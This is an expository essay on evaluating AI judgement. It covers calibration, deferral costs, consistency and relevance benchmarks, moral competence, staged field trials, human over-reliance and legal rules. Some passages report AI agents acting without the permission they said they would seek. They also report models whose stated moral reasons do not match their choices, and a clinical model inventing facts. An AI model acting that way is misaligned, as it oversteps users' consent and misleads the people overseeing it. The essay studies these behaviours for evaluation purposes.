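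Some decisions never have a clear outcome. For example, no later event shows whether a news summary was fair, so researchers may use experts' opinions as the standard. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Forum AI does this. The company interviews experts about how they reach their conclusions, turns the interviews into written standards and adjusts an AI grader until it applies the standards as experts do. The grader scored 0.86 against the experts' consensus on the neutrality of AI answers about the news. The score runs from 0 to 1, and both misses and false alarms lower it.

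The company was testing its own method, and the experts' judgements may not be a reliable standard. Goldfarb and colleagues cite research showing that expert intuition is reliable where situations follow regular patterns and experts get feedback on their mistakes. Experts judging neutrality probably don't get that feedback, so agreement with them may show only that the grader reproduces their opinions.

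### Judgement as commitment and answerability

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, defended the other view in his 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*. In his talk *Reckoning and Judgment*, Smith calls the calculation that computers excel at "reckoning". He defines judgement as deliberative thought "grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action" that suits the situation. According to Philosophy Now's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith*, more computing power would not turn reckoning into judgement, because the obstacle is how algorithms engage with the world. *The Human and the Mechanical* (2024) explains that, for Smith, a system would have to be "existentially committed" to have judgement, meaning directed towards reality and caring about the difference between true and false.

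For example, a system can work out what follows from a patient's medical record. A doctor with judgement in Smith's sense cares about the patient, and will distrust the record if it doesn't match the patient. Suppose a system also compared records with patients and reliably corrected the errors. Smith could still say it didn't care about the patients, and no test of its decisions would show whether he was right.

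Answerability is easier to check. *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (2026) sets three core conditions for responsibility: someone must own the judgement, its reasons must be statable, and counterexamples must be able to change it. Researchers can test a model on the last two by asking for its reasons and then presenting good and bad objections. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) also includes sanctions. It defines an agent as accountable to a forum, such as a court, if the forum can demand information from it, discuss that information with it and punish it.

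Sanctions apply least well to today's systems. A company can withdraw a model, but the company bears the loss. A tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for what it had told a passenger about fares.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) argues that accountability doesn't depend on an inner life. Its example is an AI system that carries out a dead person's will. The system is judged by whether it follows that person's values, manages the assets competently and resists manipulation, none of which requires conscious intent. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that only a conscious being can decide well, but it leaves open who compensates the heirs if the system fails.

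In *The Ineliminable Anchor*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that people must set the standards even if machines do the checking. A monitor that reads only a system's own records can't always tell whether the system still serves its goal. Similarly, a reference in a scientific paper looks the same whether or not the cited work exists, so a checker has to look outside the paper. Software could supply this outside information, as Li and colleagues accept. But they argue that only people should have the authority to set and revise goals, because the systems they discuss serve human purposes. This is a claim about who has the right to decide, so it would hold even if a model's decisions were excellent.

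Having a person sign off may not be enough either. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (Hill, 2026) describes a process in which an analyst writes a careful assessment, an AI system summarises it accurately, a manager turns it into a briefing and an executive approves it. The analyst's warnings can get lost along the way even if everyone does competent work. An organisation could test for this by asking the executive which assumptions the recommendation depends on.

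People who equate judgement with making good decisions would accept a long enough record of scored decisions as proof that a system has it. Smith would take the same record as proof only of good reckoning. People who stress answerability would also want to see that the system responds to objections, and that a person or institution can reverse its decisions and answer for its mistakes. That person or institution still needs to know how good the decisions are, so the measurements below are useful on either view.

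### Calibration

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Researchers often score stated probabilities with

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. Saying 50% every time scores 0.25. Suppose a model gives each of 100 answers a 90% probability of being right. If 90 are right, it scores 0.09. If only 70 are right, it scores 0.25, the same as saying 50% every time. Saying 70% would have scored 0.21.

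Good judgement requires more than calibration. If 70% of an insurer's claims are valid, a model that gives every claim a 70% chance of being valid is perfectly calibrated but can't help staff find the invalid ones. Another model might give half the claims a 95% chance and the other half a 45% chance, and 95% of the first group and 45% of the second might turn out to be valid. It is equally well calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.15 instead of 0.21 (lower is better).

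The results of Rabanser and colleagues suggest that recent agents have improved more at calibration than at telling their successes from their failures. A large bias can also make only a small difference to a Brier score. In Spiro's forecasting study, for example, removing the models' bias of 7 to 14 percentage points would improve their scores by only 0.005 to 0.02.

### When to pass a case to a person

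Deferral, or passing a case to a person, depends directly on these probabilities. If an error costs 100 and human review costs 5, a system should decide alone only when

chance of error × 100 < 5

which means a chance of error below 5%. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 claims. The system has a 1% chance of error on 800 of them and a 20% chance on the other 200, and reviewers are always right.

| Chance of error that the system states | Claims reviewed | Expected errors | Total cost |
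|---|---|---|---|
| The true chance, 1% or 20% | 200 | 8 | 1,800 |
| A fifth of the true chance, 0.2% or 4% | 0 | 48 | 4,800 |
| The average, 4.8%, for every claim | 0 | 48 | 4,800 |
| Irrelevant, because staff review everything | 1,000 | 0 | 5,000 |

Overconfidence costs the insurer 3,000 here and leaves it barely better off than if staff had reviewed every claim. Stating the average for every claim is just as expensive, even though it is calibrated. Underconfidence usually costs less, because an unnecessary review wastes at most 5, while wrongly skipping a review can cost up to 95 more than doing the review.

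Real reviewers make mistakes too. If they get 2% of cases wrong, a review costs 7 once those mistakes are counted, and the system should decide alone when its chance of error is at most 7%. Li and colleagues point out that people who check AI output sometimes change correct answers to wrong ones.

An agent can't stop for review after every step of a long task. Li and colleagues therefore calculate how many steps it may take between checks:

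number of steps = ln(target) / ln(p), rounded down

Here p is the chance that a step is right if all earlier ones were, and the target is the lowest acceptable chance that the whole stretch is free of errors. With a target of 50%, an agent that gets 95% of steps right can take 13 steps, and one that gets 99% right can take 68. If a developer believes p is 99% when it is 95%, the agent will run for 68 steps with a 3% chance of getting them all right. Li and colleagues also recommend a check before any irreversible action.

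### Consistency

In a noise audit, several professionals decide the same cases separately, and the spread of their decisions shows how much a decision depends on who gets the case. Researchers can run a similar test on a single model by repeating a case, rewording it or reordering the options. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could strongly affect models' answers to moral questions. They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral views could not be upheld.

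*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, October 2026) tested consistency in a more practical setting, where an agent must decide whether to act or ask its user first. The benchmark has 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction, some context and one proposed action. In one scenario, a user wants to clean up generated files, and the proposed action is to delete a thumbnail permanently. The model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Three computer science students labelled the scenarios to provide a human standard, but they agreed only moderately.

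Ten models answered 48 of the scenarios in five equivalent formats, including a menu, a reordered menu and an open question. The format changed how often Claude Opus 4.8 chose to act by at most 4.2 percentage points, but changed GPT-OSS-20B's rate by 52.5 points. Varying the order of the options is an easy remedy. For nine of the ten models, it brought the answers closer to the students' votes than any other format did, as measured by a version of the Brier score.

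### Relevance

A model that asks permission for everything is consistent but has poor judgement, because a sound decision also has to change when an important fact changes. Pochampally tests this with 48 pairs of scenarios that are meant to differ in one feature: whether the user requested the action, how much is at stake, whether anyone can undo the action, or whether other people will see the result. For instance, moving a thumbnail to the Trash is easier to undo than deleting it permanently.

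Agreement with people was a poor guide to this ability. Pochampally wrote a three-line rule that looks for risky words and phrases that signal missing information. It matched the students' majority label in 69.1% of scenarios, more often than eight of the ten models, but its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs. The models responded as intended in 46% to 71% of pairs. He wrote the rule after seeing the benchmark, so the comparison isn't fair to the models, but it shows that a high score is possible while ignoring what matters. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed with the students most often, at 73.4%, yet it acted equally often in both versions of each of the 12 pairs about stakes.

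Models responded most strongly to whether the user had requested the action. When the user hadn't, the models chose to act 78 to 100 percentage points less often, while the students' votes for acting fell by only 28 points. When the action was irreversible, the models chose to act 17 to 63 points less often. The results for stakes and reversibility are rough because 13 of the 24 pairs testing them also differ in some other way.

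### What models say and what they do

A model can give good answers about when to ask the user and still not ask while it is working. Pochampally turned the same 48 scenarios into tasks that the models had to carry out with simulated tools. The models could always ask the user, but every model did so less often than when it was judging a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate of asking fell from 47.5% to 4.2%.

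The two settings differ in several ways, so the cause is unclear. While working, the models had to construct their own actions instead of judging a proposed one, and nothing reminded them that permission might matter. Some of the fall could be harmless if agents chose safer actions that needed no permission. But a user who relied on Gemini's answers would expect it to ask in nearly half of these tasks, when it actually asked in about one in 24.

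The models did much better with written rules. Pochampally gave three of them cases in which a stated policy determined whether to act or ask. Their average accuracy across the cases where they should act and those where they should ask was between 97.3% and 100%. All six errors were unnecessary questions. An organisation can therefore avoid many problems by writing down when an agent needs permission. But these results are weak evidence about judgement, which matters most in cases that no rule settles. The scenarios are also short and invented, and none of the models is from the GPT-6 generation.

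### Too much caution and too little

Unlike more ability, more caution isn't usually better. When judging proposed actions, GPT-5.6 Sol chose to act in 55% of the cases where the students would have held back, and held back in 19% of the cases where the students would have acted. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the figures were 20% and 29%. Which model is preferable depends on whether a harmful action or an unnecessary question is worse for the user.

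Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, a paper from February 2026, propose a way to measure such tendencies, or propensities. Each task has an ideal band from l to u. A system with propensity θ probably succeeds if θ lies inside the band:

chance of success = A × σ(a × (θ − l)) × σ(a × (u − θ))

The first logistic function σ penalises too little of the tendency, and the second too much. The slope a is steeper for narrow bands, and A scales the curve to reach 100% in the middle.

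One of their examples offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option has the highest average payout, at $15. On a scale where higher numbers mean more aversion to risk, the band runs from −3 to 1. With a basic slope of 1, a system at −1 is certain to choose correctly, and a system at 1 has a 54% chance of doing so. The chance falls to 17% for an overly cautious system at 2 or a reckless one at −4.

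The researchers used prompts to make 12 models more or less inclined to take risks, favour red over blue, seek company or answer questions beyond their knowledge. The measured propensities mostly followed the prompts. Without these prompts, Llama 3.2 scored −2.79 for risk aversion, meaning it was strongly risk-seeking.

Adding propensity ratings to ADeLe's ability ratings improved predictions of success only slightly. On 360 questions, half of them unanswerable, adding ratings of how strongly each question encourages a model to overreach raised the chance that the predictor ranked a success above a failure by just under 0.02. On six ordinary benchmarks, propensity ratings raised that chance by 0.019 when the benchmark was new to the predictor, and hardly at all when it was familiar.

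Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect propensities to matter more for agents on long tasks. That is plausible, but they measured propensities with multiple-choice questions. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was the most cautious model when it judged Pochampally's scenarios, but when it worked through them it asked in only 4.2%. An agent's caution may therefore need to be measured while it works.

### Right answers and right reasons

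Two models might recommend the same patient for a kidney transplant, one because she needs it most and the other because her name came first on the list. Researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities use "moral performance" for the ability to give acceptable answers and "moral competence" for the ability to give them for morally relevant reasons. In a paper in *Nature*, they propose how to test for moral competence. UAB Reporter (2026), which covers research at co-author Joshua May's university, describes the proposal.

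A model may repeat moral arguments from its training data without weighing the case, which the proposal calls the facsimile problem. The proposal therefore recommends new questions that models can't have seen and that don't give away the expected answer. It also recommends changing details that should affect the answer and details that shouldn't. For example, lying to a spouse is more acceptable when it hides plans for a surprise party, but the day of the week makes no difference. Much of the proposal applies tests of relevance and consistency to moral questions.

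In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers and found that existing tests put too much emphasis on models' verdicts and too little on the quality of their reasoning. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) shows why such tests can mislead. Models generally reasoned better than non-experts about tidy moral cases, but several did worse than people when the important facts were buried among irrelevant ones.

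Asking a model to explain its choices isn't a reliable way to test its judgement. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) found that 13 models, whatever their size, nearly always used the language of the most mature stages of moral reasoning. Some of them chose actions that didn't match their stated justifications. Such a mismatch is good evidence that the explanation didn't produce the choice, but a match doesn't prove that it did.

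Cultures also disagree about what is right, so the researchers suggest that evaluators may need separate tests for different cultures. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) instead proposes checking whether a model meets structural conditions for coherent moral reasoning before deciding which values it should have. This would avoid using one group of people as the standard, but a model could reason coherently and still have terrible values.

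May doesn't think current systems are morally competent, but thinks future ones might be. Passing the proposed tests would show that a system's answers depend on the right facts. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a stronger sense of moral competence, which includes responsibility and concern for others, and holds that current models lack it. A system could pass all the tests without meeting that standard, so Smith would probably still call its answers reckoning.

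## Field evidence before a decision is automated

A model can answer invented scenarios sensibly and still do badly with a hospital's patients or an insurer's claims. An organisation can find this out in four stages, each usually more expensive than the one before:

| Stage | Whose decision takes effect | What it can show for the first time |
|---|---|---|
| Past cases | The person who decided at the time | Errors on real records |
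| Silent running | The person's | Errors on live data |
| Randomised trial | Depends on the design | Whether using the system changes outcomes |
| Limited release | The system's, for some cases | Rare failures, and how people adapt |

### Past cases

Past cases are easy to gather because the records already exist. They are also messier than exam questions, which present the relevant facts neatly. *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026) describes studies in which medical models did worse when they had to ask follow-up questions or revise a decision as new details emerged. In another study, researchers changed exam questions so that the right answer became "none of the other answers". The reasoning required stayed the same, but the accuracy of some leading models fell by more than a third.

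Few studies of clinical AI have used real patient records. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the share at 5% of more than 500 studies. Handler traces this figure to a review in the medical journal *JAMA* of 519 studies of language models published between January 2022 and February 2024. The review therefore leaves out image classifiers and scoring models, and it is now old. In *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine*, Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) found 4,609 studies up to September 2025, of which 1,048 (23%) used real patient data. Only 19 of those 1,048 were prospective randomised trials. The two reviews may define real data differently, so the share may not have risen as much as it seems.

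Good results on one organisation's records may not carry over to another's. Epic, a maker of hospital records software, sold a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had reported that the model had a 0.76 to 0.83 probability of ranking a patient with sepsis above one without. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan measured 0.63 on their own hospital's patients, where guessing gives 0.5. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) report in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* that the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all patients.

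About 7% of the hospital stays involved sepsis. In 1,000 stays, the model would raise 180 alerts, and only about 23 would be for patients with sepsis. Epic has since revised the model, but the case shows why a hospital should test a system on its own records before using it.

### Outcomes that nobody observed

Records of past decisions are incomplete when the decision determines which outcomes people can observe. For example, a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The record shows whether a released defendant failed to return to court, but nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have returned if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Lenders have it too, because they never learn whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid.

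The missing outcomes can mislead a model badly. Suppose that, among young men with one earlier arrest, judges release only those whose families come to court. If the records don't mention families, a model fitted to the released men will predict that young men with one earlier arrest nearly always return to court, and will recommend releasing the jailed men too.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, get round part of this problem by using differences between judges in New York City. The courts assign cases more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. With invented numbers, the method works like this:

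1. Lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants, and 18 of the 90 fail to return.
2. Strict judges release 80 of every 100, and 14 fail to return.
3. An algorithm ranks the 90 defendants whom the lenient judges released and picks out the riskiest ten. The records show that seven of these ten failed to return.
4. Jailing those ten would have left 80 released defendants, of whom 11 failed to return.

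At the same release rate, the algorithm's choices lead to 11 failures and the strict judges' to 14. The comparison uses only observed outcomes.

Kleinberg and colleagues also estimated what would happen if the algorithm decided every case. It could reduce crime, which here mainly means failing to return to court, by up to about 25% without jailing more people. It could instead jail about 42% fewer people without increasing crime. The algorithm would release some defendants whom judges had jailed, so the researchers had to estimate their outcomes from those of released defendants with similar records. If the jailed defendants were riskier than those released defendants, the true gains would be smaller.

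The step-by-step comparison avoids that assumption, but it tests only stricter decisions, so it can't show what would happen to people whom even lenient judges jail. Another approach extends the trend across judges to a hypothetical judge who releases everybody, but no such judge exists to check the result against.

Judges may also care about violent crime or racial inequality, not only whether a defendant returns. Kleinberg and colleagues report that the algorithm could reduce both. They found similar gains in national data and concluded that judges often respond to irrelevant details as if they were informative. These results are strong evidence that judges rank defendants poorly. But a simulation can't show what judges would do if they received the algorithm's scores and were free to ignore them.

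### Silent running

In silent running, the system receives live cases and records its answers, but the people making the decisions don't see those answers. This shows whether the information the system needs is available when the decision has to be made. Tests on old records can miss this problem, because the records often include facts entered later. For example, a sepsis model might do well on old records by using a blood test whose result arrived hours after the doctor had to act.

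Silent running also allows a fair comparison with staff, since both decide the same cases independently. Suppose an insurer's model and staff disagree about whether to pay 500 claims out of 10,000. Specialists review the 500 without knowing which answer came from the model, and agree with the model on 300. The model therefore made 200 errors on these claims and the staff made 300. The insurer doesn't need to review the other 9,500 claims to know that the model made 100 fewer errors overall, because the model and staff were either both right or both wrong on each of them.

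Silent running poses little risk to customers because staff still make every decision. For the same reason, it can't show how staff or customers would behave once the system's answers affected decisions.

### Randomised trials

A randomised trial uses chance to decide which cases, or which staff, get the system, so differences in outcome that are too large to be luck must come from using it. Comparing outcomes before and after a launch gives weaker evidence. For example, Stanford HAI reports that deaths from sepsis fell by 17%, or 1.9 percentage points, when a hospital system in San Diego introduced a newer sepsis model. Because this compares earlier patients with later ones, other improvements in care could explain part of the fall.

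A trial that measures deaths has to be large. The San Diego figures imply that the death rate fell from about 11% to 9%. A randomised trial would need roughly 8,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* describes a proposal by Abulibdeh and colleagues for tests on past data, then a study of at least 500 patients in ordinary care, then an outcome trial of at least 2,000. A trial with 2,000 patients would have less than a one-in-three chance of detecting the San Diego difference.

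Such trials are rare. Abulibdeh and colleagues examined all 1,357 AI medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by December 2025. They found registered trials for 34 devices, and only three of these devices had trials that tested outcomes such as death or readmission. Their search relied on trial registrations linked from the FDA's pages, so it probably missed some trials. Most devices reach the US market by a route that requires the maker to show substantial equivalence to a device already on sale but doesn't require evidence that patients do better.

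One of the largest trials is MASAI, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women in Sweden to two ways of reading mammograms. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, an AI system rated the risk of cancer, and two radiologists read only the mammograms with the highest rating. One radiologist read each of the others, using the system's markings. In the AI group, radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the control group, and did 44% fewer readings.

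Finding more cancers isn't enough to show a benefit, because some of them would never have caused harm, so the researchers also counted cancers diagnosed between screenings. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. The difference could be due to chance, but the result makes it unlikely that the AI group did much worse. The system set how many radiologists read each mammogram, but radiologists decided which women to call back.

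In Kenya, the clinic chain Penda Health and OpenAI tested a system that read clinicians' notes during visits and warned of possible mistakes. Clinicians could ignore the warnings. The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics and compared clinicians with and without the system. Doctors who later reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the system. Patients' reports of their recovery showed no clear difference between the groups.

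In the randomised trial described in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a language model also only advised general cardiologists. They reported that 6.5% of its responses contained clinically significant invented facts, such as a feature that a heart scan hadn't shown. They usually noticed these inventions, and they made fewer errors with the model than without it. The paper calls it premature to let such models work alone, and the trial didn't test that use.

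All three results are about people and AI working together. If an organisation later removed the person, it would be using an untested system. A trial of an automated decision-maker has to let the system's output take effect without a person deciding the case.

### Limited release with a means of reversal

In a limited release, the system decides a small share of real cases, and the organisation can switch it off and correct its decisions. Even a large trial can miss a failure that affects one case in 100,000, but months of use may reveal it. People also adapt to the system; customers, for example, may learn which words get a claim approved.

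Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, argue that organisations need long studies across many sites as well as benchmarks and local pilots. They cite a workplace study in which employees using generative AI took on more tasks at once and their work became more intense and fragmented, although capability scores had suggested that the AI would save them time.

To be able to go back to human decisions, the organisation has to keep enough trained staff to take over the work and decide beforehand which results would make it stop automating. It also makes sense to start with decisions that people can undo. An insurer can later pay a claim that its model wrongly refused, but a patient may die if a hospital's model misses sepsis.

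A limited release can also fill in some of the missing outcomes in past records. Suppose a bank lends £500 to each of 400 applicants chosen at random from those its model would reject. If 20% default, the bank loses at most £40,000 and learns the group's default rate to within about 4 percentage points. A court could hardly release defendants at random for the same purpose, so the bail problem is harder to solve.

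### Why human review is not enough

Many organisations plan to have a person check the system's decisions, but people often follow bad advice. In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious mammograms looked. The radiologists saw suggestions they believed came from an AI system, some of which the researchers had made wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
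|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Long | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Nobody rated the images without a suggestion, so the experiment doesn't show exactly how much harm the wrong suggestions did. But a drop of 37 to 60 percentage points is hard to explain without over-reliance. Handler reports that in several newer studies, clinicians followed wrong AI advice even when they could have detected the error.

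Reviewers may also lose skill. Doctors at four Polish clinics began using AI to spot growths during some colonoscopies. In colonoscopies without AI, they found a precancerous growth 28.4% of the time before the clinics introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The patients may also have changed, so this is weaker evidence than a trial.

The Council on Criminal Justice's *Assessing AI for Criminal Justice* (2026) sets conditions for meaningful oversight. Reviewers need the relevant information, enough time, training and the authority to overrule the system, and they must document their decisions and answer for them. A reviewer who must approve 500 decisions in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each. An organisation can measure how well review works by slipping known errors into the queue and counting how many the reviewers correct.

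### Whether accuracy makes a decision legitimate

Even a system that passes every stage may have no right to decide. In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan object to systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and base a decision about that person on the prediction. They argue that accuracy alone can't justify such systems. Among their reasons are these:

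- A good prediction doesn't show which response would help. Predicting who will miss court doesn't show that jail is the best answer. In New York experiments with people summoned for minor offences, text reminders reduced missed court dates by about a fifth.
- The outcome in the records may not be the one people care about, as when a model predicts arrests instead of offences.
- Many events in people's lives are hard to predict, however much data a developer has.
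- The people affected often can't challenge the decision effectively.

Defenders reply that human decisions must meet the same standard. A bail judge also predicts whether a defendant will return to court, and Kleinberg and colleagues' results suggest that judges often predict this badly. Caputo (2025) notes in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* that algorithms may improve on biased or inattentive judges, and that a known fault may be easier to correct in an algorithm than in a person.

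This is a good answer to objections about accuracy, because rejecting an algorithm may leave the decision to a worse predictor. It is less convincing as an answer to objections about the right to challenge a decision. A defendant can argue with a judge, and a higher court can review the judge's reasons. A fault in an algorithm also affects every case it decides, which can be many more than one biased judge hears.

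The same standard would require algorithms to give reasons too. Caputo points out that courts often can't tell whether an expert agency made the right decision, but they can check that it considered all the evidence and gave its true reasons. This test would be hard for language models to pass, since their stated reasons don't always match their choices. The reply also doesn't address the point about reminders, which applies equally to judges. A trial would have to compare different responses as well as different ways of predicting.

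### What the law requires

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to complete an algorithmic impact assessment and publish the results before using an automated decision system. The assessment is a questionnaire that assigns the system to one of four impact levels, depending partly on how long its effects last and whether they are reversible. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision.

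The EU's AI Act sets special duties for high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits. Their makers must manage risks, test and document the systems, and design them so that people can oversee them. Before using these systems, public bodies and some companies must assess the effects on people's fundamental rights. These duties will apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An amending law postponed them in July 2026, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

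Neither law requires a randomised trial or proof that a system does better than the people it replaces. The Council on Criminal Justice asks US agencies to check whether a system outperforms the alternatives, and to reject any system that decides on detention or sentencing without the possibility of substantial human review. However, its framework is voluntary guidance.
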